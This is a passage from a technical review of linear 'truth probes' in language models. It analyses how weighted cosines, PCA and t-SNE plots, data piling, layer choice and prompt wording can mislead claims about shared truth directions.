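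1. Each class mean lies δ/2 from the overall mean, so the total covariance is Σ = Σ_within + δδᵀ/4. The variance of the first probe's scores is therefore *w*ᵀΣ*w* = 1 + *s*²/4.
2. Since *v* = Σ_within⁻¹δ and *v*·δ = *z*², multiplying gives Σ*v* = (1 + *z*²/4)δ. It follows that *w*ᵀΣ*v* = (1 + *z*²/4)*s* and *v*ᵀΣ*v* = *z*²(1 + *z*²/4).
3. Putting these into the formula gives

weighted cosine = (*s*/*z*)·√((1 + *z*²/4)/(1 + *s*²/4)).

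As *z* grows, this approaches *s*/√(4 + *s*²).

If the scores within each class are also Gaussian, then AUROC = Φ(*s*/√2), as before. The two formulas give:

| *s* | Weighted cosine (large *z*) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.998 |

Both columns level off as *s* increases, so AUROC plotted against cosine is close to a straight line until transfer is nearly perfect. AUROC rises by 0.58 per unit of cosine between *s* = 0 and *s* = 1, and by 0.62 between 1 and 2. The slope then falls to 0.49 and 0.23 over the next two steps.

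The Gaussian assumption does not seem to be a serious weakness. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte found that most score distributions were close to Gaussian, and in simulations the line still held for distributions that were clearly non-Gaussian. In *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, Austin and Steyerberg (2012) predicted AUROC from the standardised difference in means for several non-Gaussian distributions. Their predictions were reasonably accurate, though least so for the heavily skewed log-normal. In data on heart-attack patients, the formula predicted an AUROC of 0.760 for age as a predictor of death within 30 days, and the actual value was 0.759.

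The limit *s*/√(4 + *s*²) is the correlation between the first probe's scores and the true/false labels. A target probe that separates the classes perfectly gives one score to all true statements and another to all false ones, so correlating *w*'s scores with *v*'s is the same as correlating them with the labels. Salgado (2018), in *Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen’s d*, gives the same formula as the standard conversion from a difference between two equally large groups to a correlation with group membership.

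In these experiments, *v* probably nearly reproduced the labels because it overfitted. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte report that *z* was above 20 for every dataset and between 88 and 478 for the truth datasets at layer 33. But they computed *z* on the same half of the data they used to fit the probes, which contained at most about 2,000 examples, while the activations had at least 3,584 coordinates. With more coordinates than examples, a linear probe can usually reproduce its training labels with almost no spread within each class. On held-out data, these probes had AUROCs above 0.95, which requires a d′ of only about 2.3.

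If so, the weighted cosine nearly equaled the correlation between *w*'s scores and the labels in one half of the target data. An R² of 0.98 would then mostly show that a probe's performance on one half of a dataset predicts its performance on the other half.

### Where the straight line breaks

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte identify four conditions under which the relationship is no longer close to one straight line:

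| Condition | Data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Σ is the within-class covariance, not the total | Truth datasets | 0.83 |
| *v* is a difference-of-means vector | Truth datasets | 0.79 |
| The target's best separation *z* is small | Simulated, *z* from 0.1 to 2 | 0.67 |
| True and false statements are unequal in number | Simulated, smaller class from 50% to 0.4% | 0.84 |

With the within-class covariance, the weighted cosine is exactly *s*/*z*. It no longer levels off as *s* increases, but AUROC still levels off, so the plot is S-shaped. *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) also uses this version to calculate how often two linear classifiers give the same answer.

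The second condition matters for truth research because many studies use difference-of-means probes. Such a probe can be the one under test, *w*, because the proof allows *w* to be any vector. A problem arises only when it is the reference *v*, because its scores may include variation unrelated to the labels. If activations scatter equally in all directions, the difference of means is the Fisher vector and the problem disappears. The plain cosine can also determine how well such probes transfer. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves such a result for probes that distinguish squares from circles, trained on red shapes and tested on blue ones. The larger the angle between the two mean differences, the less the red probe separates the blue shapes.

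When *z* is small, even the target's own probe performs poorly. The weighted cosine reaches 1 when *w* performs as well as that probe, which for *z* = 1 is an AUROC of only 0.76. Datasets with different small values of *z* therefore lie on lines with different slopes. Real truth datasets could have a small *z* if the labels are noisy or the model has not learned the facts, and a weighted cosine of 0.9 would then be compatible with weak transfer.

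Unequal classes lower the weighted cosine without lowering AUROC. If a fraction π of the statements are true, the 4 in the limit becomes 1/(π(1 − π)), as in Salgado's conversion for unequal groups. At *s* = 2, the AUROC is 0.92 regardless of class balance, but the weighted cosine falls from 0.71 with equal classes to 0.51 when the smaller class has 10% of the statements, and to 0.20 when it has 1%. A lie detector tested on realistic data, where lies are rare, could therefore work well despite a low weighted cosine.

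### Using the two cosines for diagnosis

In this theory, the weighted cosine and transfer AUROC are both increasing functions of *s* for any given target, so one can calculate the cosine from the AUROC without looking at the probe vectors. An AUROC of 0.99 implies a cosine of about 0.85 when *z* is large, and an AUROC of 0.60 implies about 0.18. A low weighted cosine therefore gives the same information as poor transfer and is not additional evidence that the model lacks a shared feature.

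Ying and colleagues write that the geometry of the probe directions explains the pattern of transfer. The weighted cosine shows which differences between vectors affect the scores, but not whether the vectors differ because the model has no shared direction or because the probes failed to find one. The paper has better evidence for a shared direction from joint training and from erasing directions, neither of which depends on this measure.

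The weighted cosine also does not reduce the labelling needed, because training *v* requires labelled statements from the target dataset, and anyone who has those can measure the AUROC of *w* directly. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest finding *v* with an unsupervised method such as contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. But the drop to 0.79 with difference-of-means vectors shows that the prediction is less accurate when *v* is not close to the Fisher vector, and an unsupervised method might find a direction unrelated to truth. Correlating two existing probes' scores on unlabelled target statements also requires no labels, but it shows only whether the probes agree, and both could be detecting the same dataset-specific correlate of truth.

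The weighted cosine is most useful alongside the plain one. If the plain cosine is low and the weighted cosine is high, the two probes differ mainly along directions where the target data do not vary. For example, the definitional and empirical probes had a plain cosine near zero, but the definitional probe separated true from false empirical statements almost perfectly. The angle between the vectors is therefore no evidence that the model represents the two kinds of truth separately. A high weighted cosine does not prove that the common direction represents truth, since a shared confound would also produce one.

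When the plain cosine is high but the weighted one is low, the vectors agree mostly along directions in which the data varies little, as in the second row of the two-coordinate example. Someone who reported only the plain cosine would conclude that the probes had found the same feature, even though their scores did not agree.

Ying and colleagues apply this criticism to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, arguing that its correlation of 0.59 between plain cosine and transfer reflects a limitation of the plain cosine. They are probably right, but a better measure would not settle the paper's main question. Most of its probes transferred poorly, so most of the weighted cosines would be low too. Their correlation with transfer might rise to nearly 1, but the theory predicts this whether or not the model has a common truth direction, so it would not be strong evidence of separate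 ones.

When the plain and weighted cosines are both low, both explanations are still possible. In the earlier example where t_G and t_P were equally long, the affirmative and negated probes had a plain cosine of 0, and their weighted cosine is also 0 on either dataset. Yet the formula gives t_G a weighted cosine of 0.91 with each dataset's own probe. The cosine between the two probes doesn't show that such a direction exists, and all of these values would be the same if the model had two unrelated truth features.

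## Principal-component plots and how they mislead

Besides comparing probes with accuracy matrices and cosines, many papers plot the activations themselves, showing each statement as a dot coloured by whether it is true or false. Readers can then see whether true and false statements form separate clusters, and whether the clusters from two datasets line up. Most of these plots use principal component analysis (PCA), which picks its axes without the truth labels and so cannot overfit to them as a probe can. But PCA picks the directions along which activations vary most, and these may not separate true statements from false ones.

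### Making the plot

A typical plot takes five steps:

1. Choose the datasets, the layer and the token, and collect one activation per statement.
2. Centre the activations by subtracting a mean, either one mean for all the statements or a separate one for each dataset.
3. Find the unit vector *v*₁ along which the centred activations have the largest variance, then the vector *v*₂ with the largest variance among directions orthogonal to *v*₁. These are the first two principal components.
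4. Place each statement at the point (*v*₁·*h*, *v*₂·*h*), where *h* is its centred activation.
5. Colour the points by truth.

The components are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component. A component's share of the total variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so true statements may appear on the left in one plot and on the right in another without any difference in the data.

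A plot of the first two principal components shows truth only if the activations for true and false statements are far enough apart. In a balanced dataset whose class means differ by δ, this separation adds |δ|²/4 to the variance along δ. If the standard deviation along δ within each class is *s* and the means are 4*s* apart (d′ = 4), the total variance along δ is *s*² + 4*s*² = 5*s*². An unrelated direction with a standard deviation above about 2.2*s* therefore ranks higher. Two such directions are enough to keep truth out of the plot, even though a probe along δ would have an AUROC of 0.998.

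### Aligned, opposite and orthogonal clusters

Marks and Tegmark plotted activations at each statement's final full stop, mostly from layer 15 in LLaMA-2-13B. They gave the model only the statements, without asking it to judge them, and centred each dataset's activations separately. In the 13B and 70B models, the true and false statements of each template dataset formed separate clusters in the first two principal components.

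They then fitted the components on the cities dataset alone and projected other datasets onto them. The first component also separated true from false statements in those datasets, including less tidy ones from earlier papers. This is in effect a transfer test that uses a direction found without labels instead of a probe. The result is good evidence that the datasets share a linear feature, but the plot cannot show that the feature is truth.

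In other pairs of datasets, true and false statements did not separate in the same direction in every model. When Marks and Tegmark plotted larger_than and smaller_than together, the 7B model's representations clustered by surface features such as the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated within each dataset but in opposite directions, and in the 70B model they separated in the same direction. The axis separating true from false plain statements in the 13B model was roughly perpendicular to the axis for their negations, at least at the layers plotted.

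Marks and Tegmark explain these patterns with two features. The feature *f*⁺ correlates with truth in both datasets, while *f*⁻ correlates positively with truth in one and negatively in the other. For cities and neg_cities, *f*⁺ might be truth itself, and *f*⁻ might be how closely the model associates the city with the country. They call a feature salient if the activations have high variance along it.

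| Salient features | Expected plot |
|---|---|
| *f*⁺ only | Both datasets separate along one axis, in the same direction |
| *f*⁻ only | Both separate along one axis, in opposite directions |
| Both | The two axes of separation are roughly perpendicular |

These features play the same roles as t_G and t_P, and the plot is ambiguous in the same way. Two unrelated features, one for each dataset, would also produce perpendicular axes, so the plot is consistent with Marks and Tegmark's account but does not test it.

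The orientation of the plot can also mislead. If *f*⁺ and *f*⁻ are equally salient, the four class means form a square, and the variance is the same in every direction within its plane. The orientation PCA gives the square then depends on sampling noise. In one orientation, *f*⁺ lies along the horizontal axis and looks like a general truth direction. If the square is rotated by 45°, each dataset lies along its own axis, and the plot appears to show two separate features.

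If *f*⁻ is the more salient of the two, the first component lies mostly along it. Vicidomini found this in Qwen2.5-1.5B by computing the main direction of the activation differences between paired true and false statements, some affirmative and some negated. That direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. In the same model, t_G separated true from false negated statements well, but a plot of this component alone, coloured by truth, would have shown the colours mixed together. A reader might have concluded from it that affirmative and negated statements share no truth direction.

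### Principal components of class means

To count truth directions with PCA, Bürger and colleagues first removed variation unrelated to truth. In each dataset, they subtracted the mean activation, then averaged the activations for true and false statements separately, so six affirmative datasets gave twelve points. The first principal component explained about 60% of the variance in these points, and each later component explained much less.

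A short calculation, which the paper does not include, converts this percentage into a degree of agreement between topics. When half the statements in dataset *i* are true, the dataset's mean lies midway between its class means, so its two points are +δᵢ/2 and −δᵢ/2. The twelve points therefore form six opposite pairs and contain the same information as the six difference-of-means vectors δᵢ. PCA summarises the lengths of these vectors and the cosines between them.

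Suppose there are *k* such vectors, all of the same length, and every pair has cosine *c*. In units of their squared length, the matrix of dot products has 1 on the diagonal and *c* everywhere else. Its largest eigenvalue is 1 + (*k* − 1)*c*, each of the others is 1 − *c*, and together they add up to *k*. The first component therefore explains a share of

(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)/*k*.

With *k* = 6, a share of 60% corresponds to a cosine of about 0.52. Six orthogonal vectors would give 17%, and six identical ones would give 100%.

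The real vectors will differ in length and in their cosines, so 0.52 is only a rough average. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* calls probe vectors near-orthogonal when their cosine is below 0.5. The kinds of probe differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, even when the typical cosine is close to that cut-off, one component can dominate the plot and a direction can transfer to new topics.

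Under the same assumptions, the share is also the squared cosine between each topic's vector and the first component, so a typical topic vector would have a cosine of about 0.77 (√0.6) with the common direction. The other 40% of its squared length would come from topic-specific features and sampling noise. Noise probably matters, since the dataset on classes of animals has only 164 statements.

Noise is unlikely to have produced the first component's 60% share, because chance differences in separate datasets are unrelated. If six difference vectors were computed from shuffled labels, the first component's share would be 17% or somewhat more. The expected share would be roughly a quarter if the activations varied equally along only 100 dimensions.

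When Bürger and colleagues added the six negated datasets, the first two components together explained more than 60% of the variance. If the twelve vectors were orthogonal and of equal length, two components would explain only 17%, so this also suggests that they share a lot of structure. Adding conjunctions, disjunctions and German translations did not produce a third large component.

The first component had a cosine of 0.98 with t_G, and the second had a cosine of 0.97 with t_P. This agreement is less informative than it looks. The vector t_G is proportional to the average of the twelve difference vectors, and t_P is proportional to their average after the negated ones are reversed. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated datasets, the cross terms between t_G and t_P cancel in the covariance matrix. If the two vectors are also orthogonal, differ in length and outweigh the topic-specific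 parts, PCA must return them as the first two components. PCA would return them even if the model had one truth feature for affirmative statements and another for negated ones, as long as those features had a positive cosine. The components therefore identify the plane that t_G and t_P span, but not which pair of axes within it the model uses.

### Truth outside the first two components

The two components that explained over 60% of the variance among class means explained only about 10% of the variance in the original activations. Averaging had removed most of the other variance, such as differences between individual cities. A claim that two components "explain most of the variance" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it refers to individual statements or class means.

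In an ordinary plot, the two axes show whatever varies most, which may be those other differences rather than truth. The clusters around "eighty" in LLaMA-2-7B show that the activations varied more with this word than with truth. The clusters alone do not support Marks and Tegmark's view that small models represent mainly surface features, because truth could be in a later component that the plot leaves out. The weaker transfer of probes in the 7B model is better evidence for that view.

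The variance a feature takes up may also be a poor guide to its importance to the model. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that how strongly a network represents a feature depends on how complex the feature is, how common it is and when the network learned it. The paper warns that PCA gives priority to high-variance features, and speculates that in brains the most interesting signals may be in the low-variance components. If language models have similar biases, the presence of a particular word could easily take up more variance than the truth of the whole statement.

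Biologists have had the same problem with measurements of body shape. *Thirty years of geometric morphometrics* gives an example in which the first two principal components classified 64% of individuals correctly as male or female, and using more components raised this above 80%. A plot of the first two components therefore left out part of a real difference between the sexes.

Vicidomini measured how much information about truth a single principal component misses in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The component was computed from the differences between paired true and false statements. These differences cancel much of the variation in topic, so the component was more likely to capture truth than one in an ordinary plot. The table compares its AUROC on held-out pairs with that of a logistic-regression probe that could use every dimension. CounterFact is a collection of facts and altered versions of them,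 many about obscure people.

| Statements | Main component | Full probe |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 |

The gap is largest for the mixture. Vicidomini takes this as a sign that the truth direction itself varies with the material, so one component cannot work for both collections. This may be right, but the probe was trained and tested on the same mixture, so it could also have gained from features that correlate with truth only within one collection. In that case, part of the gap has nothing to do with truth.

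### Choices that make a plot clearer

Researchers often design their data so that truth will stand out, which is reasonable for an illustration but makes the plot less representative. Marks and Tegmark restricted their number comparisons to values between 51 and 99 for the sake of the plots. LLaMA-13B represents the size of numbers on an uneven scale, with a much larger gap between 1 and 10 than between 50 and 60. When small numbers were included, the top components mostly reflected size. The clean clusters for larger_than and smaller_than therefore depend on using a range in which the model's representation of size varies little. A plot of all numbers up to 99 might have shown no separation by truth, even if the model represented truth in the same way.

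*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* describes its PCA plots as mainly illustrative. True and false clusters were typically clearer on template datasets such as cities and sp_en_trans, but their clarity varied a lot with the dataset's complexity and the model.

The choice of token also affects the plot. When Marks and Tegmark used a statement's last word instead of the full stop after it, the top components sometimes reflected the word itself. Statements ending in "China" formed a cluster that included both true and false ones, because the false statements in the cities dataset use wrong countries chosen at random with the same frequencies as in the true statements. Without this matching, a cluster of statements ending in one country could have looked like a cluster of true statements.

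Vicidomini measured the effect of leaving out the full stop. At the embedding layer, where the model has not yet processed anything, a direction cannot separate two identical full stops, so AUROC is 0.5. Without the full stop, AUROC at that layer averaged 0.534 across six models. Leaving it out also reduced the average AUROC gap between a single direction and a full probe from 0.094 to 0.016. Truth then looked one-dimensional in every model, but Vicidomini attributes this to the identity of the last word.

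How the points are coloured can also affect how clean the clusters look. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) colours three-dimensional PCA plots of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by the model's own answers, to show which statements the model treats as true. This suits that purpose, but it tends to make the clusters look cleaner, because a statement the model gets wrong takes the colour of the wrong answer.

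The same plots show why an axis shared by two datasets may not be a truth axis. The model judged whether arguments were logically valid and whether statements were plausible. Although these are different questions, the direction from invalid to valid was roughly parallel to the direction from false to true, most clearly in layers 50 to 55 of 64. This may be because late layers prepare the answer, and "valid" and "true" are both favourable answers. Two truth datasets could line up in a plot for the same reason.

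### Offsets that centring removes

Centring each dataset separately makes directions easier to compare, but it removes any difference between the datasets' means, which matters for a lie detector. Suppose true and false statements have average scores of 5 and 3 in dataset *A*, and 1 and −1 in dataset *B*, all along the same direction. After centring, both datasets have averages of 1 and −1, and the plot shows perfect agreement. On the original scale, the false statements in *A* score higher than the true ones in *B*, so no single threshold works for both.

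An offset of this kind caused the threshold errors that Bürger and colleagues' classifier made on false city statements. The classifier made similar errors on the negated city statements and the negated translations, nearly all in one direction. Centring each dataset removes the offset, so in a centred plot t_G would seem to work almost perfectly on cities.

*A* and *B* can share a feature despite the offset, but a detector also needs a common threshold. Plotting the data twice, once after subtracting each dataset's own mean and once after subtracting a single mean for all the data, would show whether the datasets share a feature and whether they share a threshold.

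### Task clusters in a t-SNE plot

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* plots its seven question-answering datasets with t-SNE, a non-linear method designed to keep points that are close in the original space close in the plot. The plot's axes have no fixed meaning, so directions in different parts of the plot cannot be compared.

In the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, most tasks formed separate clusters. The three factual-recall datasets overlapped slightly, while biology and mathematics were clearly apart. Correct and incorrect answers differed much less than the tasks did. The paper takes this to confirm that information about truth depends on the task.

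That conclusion does not follow. Suppose the activation of every answer is

activation = μ_task + τ·t + noise,

where τ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, and *t* is the same vector for all tasks. Let the noise have a standard deviation of *s* in each direction, let *t* have length 2*s*, and let the task means be 20*s* apart in directions orthogonal to *t*. A difference in correctness then adds 16*s*² to the squared distance between two answers, and a difference in task adds 400*s*². A method based on distances would group the answers by task and barely register correctness. Yet *t* would separate correct from incorrect answers in every task with an AUROC of 0.998, and even the same threshold would work.

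If each task instead has its own truth vector of the same length, orthogonal to all the others, distances within a task follow the same pattern as before. Between tasks, the truth vectors always add 8*s*² to the squared distance, whereas a common vector adds either 0 or 16*s*². This difference would be very hard to see next to 400*s*², so the plot would look almost the same whether the model had one truth direction or seven.

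*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that any t-SNE plot with clear clusters could have come, unchanged, from strongly separated data or from data with arbitrarily weak separation. The width of the gaps in the plot therefore doesn't show how far apart the clusters really are. Earlier proofs show that t-SNE does preserve clusters that are round and well separated. The task clusters are probably real, since an arithmetic problem and a biology question have little text in common, but the paper that reports them draws a questionable conclusion from them.

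A more relevant plot would centre each task separately and project all seven onto the same two axes. It could have shown a common direction, though it might not have done so either, given how poorly most of the probes transferred.

### Axes fitted with the labels

Some plots use axes fitted to the truth labels. Bürger and colleagues, for example, plot statements on t_G and t_P. *The Confidence Manifold* uses partial least squares, which finds the directions that have the greatest covariance with the labels. For two classes, the first such direction is the difference between the class means. These axes separate true statements from false ones more clearly than principal components do, but they can also show clear clusters where there is no real difference.

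In the extreme case, a probe has more coordinates than training examples and can fit even random labels. A plot of those examples along the probe's vector would show each class as a tight pile, which statisticians call data piling. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) explains that each class can fall on a single point once *n* examples have at least *n* − 1 dimensions. According to *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022), the direction with the widest gap between the piles depends too much on the training data and classifies new data poorly.

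Averages produce a milder version of the problem, which biologists discovered in between-group PCA. This method finds the principal components of the group means and plots the individuals on them. Bookstein (2019), in *Pathologies of Between-Groups Principal Components Analysis in Geometric Morphometrics*, simulated 30 cases with 300 random variables and divided them arbitrarily into three groups of ten. The plot showed three completely separate clusters at the corners of a triangle. Twelve repetitions all gave the same picture, except for the triangle's orientation. Partial least squares gave an identical plot because the two methods are algebraically equivalent here.

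Cardini, O'Higgins and Rohlf (2019), in *Seeing distinct groups where there are none*, explain why this happens. The axes capture all of the variation among the group means, including the part due to chance, but only a small part of the variation within the groups. With *g* groups of *n* cases and *p* independent variables of equal variance, the expected share of the plotted variance that lies between groups is

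*p*/(*p* + *g*(*n* − 1)),

although the true share is zero. For three groups of 40, it is 9% with 12 variables and 75% with 360. Correlated variables weaken the effect because they behave like a smaller number of independent ones. In simulations based on real measurements of monkey skulls and marmot jaws, the false separation was smaller but still present.

The same reasoning applies to truth probes. If *N* activations have standard deviation *s* in each of *d* dimensions and a random half are labeled "true", the difference of means has an expected length of about 2*s*√(*d*/*N*). This direction separates the statements used to compute it with a d′ of about 2√(*d*/*N*). The table shows the resulting AUROC for random labels.

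| Number of statements | AUROC, 4,096 dimensions | AUROC, 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 354 (sp_en_trans) | above 0.999 | 0.77 |
| 1,496 (cities) | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| 1,968 (164 from each of twelve datasets) | 0.98 | 0.63 |

On new statements, the AUROC would be 0.5 in every row. Real activations are probably closer to the right-hand column.

The bottom row roughly matches the largest balanced training set that Bürger and colleagues could have drawn from their twelve datasets. In their plot, t_G separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. The plot likely includes the statements used to estimate t_G, in which case some of that separation could come from fitting chance patterns in those statements. The test on left-out topics is stronger evidence because t_G was not estimated from them.

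### Checking a plot

The most direct protection against false clusters is to fit the axes on some of the statements and plot only the others. Cardini and Polly (2020), in *Cross-validated Between Group PCA Scatterplots*, tested a version of this on random data. When they left out one case at a time, computed the axes from the rest, and plotted the omitted case, the false clusters largely disappeared.

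Cross-validation did not completely solve the problem. Cardini and Polly also ran significance tests on the plotted coordinates, where about 5% should have been significant by chance. With 60 or more variables, almost all the tests on the ordinary plots were significant, compared with 15% to 25% on the cross-validated ones. Tests on the original variables were significant at the correct rate of about 5%. Cardini and Polly therefore recommend testing for group differences in the full space and using the plot only as an illustration. *Overcoming the Spurious Groups Problem in Between-Group PCA* describes software that combines such a test with cross-validation.

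Researchers should hold out all the statements about a fact together, as they would for a probe's test set. Holding out a whole topic is even stricter.

Shuffling the labels shows how much separation the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, can produce by chance. The choice of layer matters even for ordinary PCA if a researcher looks at dozens of plots and publishes the clearest. Vicidomini randomly swapped "true" and "false" within the 45 pairs of well-known facts, repeated the search over all 29 layers, and recorded the best held-out AUROC. Over 200 repetitions, the average was 0.588 and the 95th percentile was 0.664. A plot with an AUROC of 0.65 would therefore have been within the range of chance, though it might look mildly encouraging. The real labels gave 0.938, so searching through layers does not explain the separation.

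A plot should also come with the share of variance that each component explains and the AUROC or d′ along each axis. The shares show how much of the variance the plot leaves out. If two components explain 10% of the variance and the colours overlap, it is worth looking at the next components or training a probe before concluding that the layer contains no truth direction. The AUROC or d′ measures how well each axis separates the classes, which is hard to judge by eye, especially when thousands of dots overlap.

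Finally, plots of different datasets should use the same axes if they are to be compared. If a researcher fits new components for each dataset, true and false statements may separate from left to right in every panel even when the truth directions are orthogonal. Marks and Tegmark avoided this by fitting the axes on their cities dataset and keeping them for the others. If another dataset separates with the same sign on those axes, the two datasets share a linear feature at that layer, which might be truth or a correlate of it. If it does not separate, the axes may have missed a shared direction with less variance, so a failed plot leaves open the same two explanations as a failed probe.

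## How layer, prompt and post-training change the alignment

Every cosine, transfer score and plot describes one layer of one version of a model, given one kind of prompt. The truth directions from two datasets can differ at one layer and align a few layers later. Marks and Tegmark found this by plotting cities and neg_cities together at successive layers of LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, true and false statements separated in opposite directions in the two datasets. These directions then became perpendicular, and in later layers they aligned. The perpendicular directions described in the previous section come from layer 12.

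Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model first computes how closely the city and the country are associated, and only later a more abstract feature such as truth. The plots can't establish this order, because the early layers could already contain a truth feature too weak to be visible in a plot. Training probes at every layer is a better test of the order.

### Nine tasks, probed at every layer

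Poulis and colleagues ran this test on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used nine sets of 1,000 to 2,000 statements, half of them true. At each of the 32 layers, they trained a logistic-regression probe on 70% of each set and tested it on the other 30%.

| Task | Example | Where truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | The city of Paris is in France. | Early to middle layers |
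| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Early to middle layers |
| Two facts joined by "and" | It is the case both that … and … | Early to middle layers |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Early to middle layers |
| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, … | Late layers |
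| Counting for two countries, six cities | Exactly 2 … are in Germany and 1 in Greece: … | Late layers |
| One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52. | Late layers |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. | Late layers, weakly |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. | Late layers, weakly |

These probes, mentioned at the start, were trained on plain facts. On negated facts, they scored false statements above true ones in layers 4 to 10 (AUROC near 0) but transferred well in the middle layers. Their accuracy on plain facts was nearly perfect throughout, so it did not reveal this change.

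The balance between t_G and t_P, which Poulis and colleagues measured at every layer, explains the reversal. If the two directions are orthogonal, their shares of the variation between true and false are proportional to their squared lengths, g² and h². We can therefore substitute these shares for g² and h² in the earlier formula for the cosine between the affirmative and negated probe vectors, (g² − h²)/(g² + h²), although Poulis and colleagues do not make this calculation.

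| Layer | Share along t_G | Share along t_P | Implied cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 | −0.58 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | 0 |

By layer 16, t_G has the larger share and t_P's share is shrinking, so the implied cosine is positive. In the earlier table, a cosine of −0.6 went with an AUROC of about 0.05 on negated statements, close to what Poulis and colleagues found in the early layers.

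The sign of the cosine at layer 7 is more reliable than its size. About half of the variation there lies along neither direction. If that half were unrelated in affirmative and negated statements, the cosine would be −0.28 instead of −0.58.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional truth subspace Bürger and colleagues found at layer 12 is a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. This seems right for t_P, which fades, but it isn't evidence against t_G, which becomes more prominent in the middle layers. Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 because of how strongly true and false statements differ there, which doesn't measure whether affirmative and negated statements separate in the same direction.

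Vicidomini measured the cosine of −0.415 in Qwen2.5-1.5B at layer 14 of 28, which was chosen for accuracy on affirmative statements alone. If this model changes across layers as Llama does, the cosine could be quite different a few layers later.

### Truth features that form later

Probes for counting and arithmetic became accurate much later than those for simple facts. The exception was counting over two cities, where the model can check each city separately instead of counting. With three cities this shortcut no longer works, and the probe's best AUROC fell from about 1 to about 0.8. Lists of four or five cities lowered it only a little further. Poulis and colleagues infer that the difficulty lies in counting itself. Statement length alone would not obviously produce such a sudden drop between two cities and three, although longer lists do make the statements longer.

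Layer 12 is a reasonable choice for studying facts about cities, but a poor one for comparing them with arithmetic. At that layer, even a probe trained on one-operation arithmetic had an AUROC of only about 0.65 on arithmetic. At layer 25, the arithmetic probe averaged 0.96 on plain, negated and joined facts. Someone who looked only at layer 12 could easily conclude that the model represents the truth of arithmetic and of geography separately. A shared feature is defined for a given layer, so one can be missing at layer 12 and present at layer 25 of the same model.

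Using a later layer does not always improve transfer between datasets. At layer 25, the probe trained on counting over two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while the probe trained on those lists scored 0.82. The two-city probe may have learned a shortcut specific to its dataset, in which case its score is weak evidence about whether a common direction exists.

A truth signal can also fade after its best layer. At each layer, Vicidomini computed the main direction of the differences between paired true and false statements and measured how well it classified new pairs. In Llama-3.2-1B, its AUROC fell from 0.69 at the best layer to 0.55 three layers later. In TinyLlama-1.1B, it fell from 0.75 to 0.57. A single direction can therefore go from a moderate signal to almost none within a few layers, though a full probe might have lost less.

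### Instructions and conversations

Most of the studies described so far give the model a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with a prompt that puts "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, taking the activation at the last token in each case. The probe vectors from the two prompts were almost orthogonal for plain, negated and joined facts, but were more similar in the last layers for counting and arithmetic. Probes trained with differently worded instructions agreed closely with one another, even when one instruction asked for "TRUE or FALSE" and another asked whether the model was able to evaluate the statement.

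Probes trained on bare statements also lost accuracy when the prompt included the instruction. The loss was large at certain layers for plain and negated facts, and consistently large for counting tasks. Arithmetic probes lost less accuracy.

But among prompts with an instruction, the probes transferred better between tasks. At layer 25, the average AUROC of the one-operation arithmetic probe on the three kinds of simple fact rose from 0.96 to 1.0. The two-operation probe, which had transferred weakly with bare statements, reached 0.96. In the two Gemma models that Poulis and colleagues tested, the improvement was mainly in transfer from counting to simple facts, so the effect of an instruction also depends on the model.

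Control prompts show that the question is not the only cause:

| Prompt | Cosine with bare-statement probes | Transfer between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Question and "Answer:" | Low | Improved for some tasks |
| Question only | High | Not reported |
| Irrelevant line and "Answer:" | Low in most layers, but higher than with the question | Similar to bare statements |

Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop made almost no difference, so the word itself seems to account for some of the rotation. Transfer seems to improve only when the prompt also includes a question.

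One possible reason is that the model is preparing its reply at that point, as it may have been in the plots of validity and plausibility. In the swapping experiment by Marks and Tegmark, activations at the end of the prompt directly encoded the model's answer. A probe at "Answer:" could therefore transfer from arithmetic to geography by detecting that the model is about to say yes. This makes a transfer score obtained with an instruction weaker evidence for a shared truth feature than the same score on bare statements.

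Earlier conversation can reverse a probe's scores. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B, using the activation at the answer. After the model was told that it was "opposite day" and given two examples of reversed answers, the probes scored wrong answers to new science questions as more factual than right ones.

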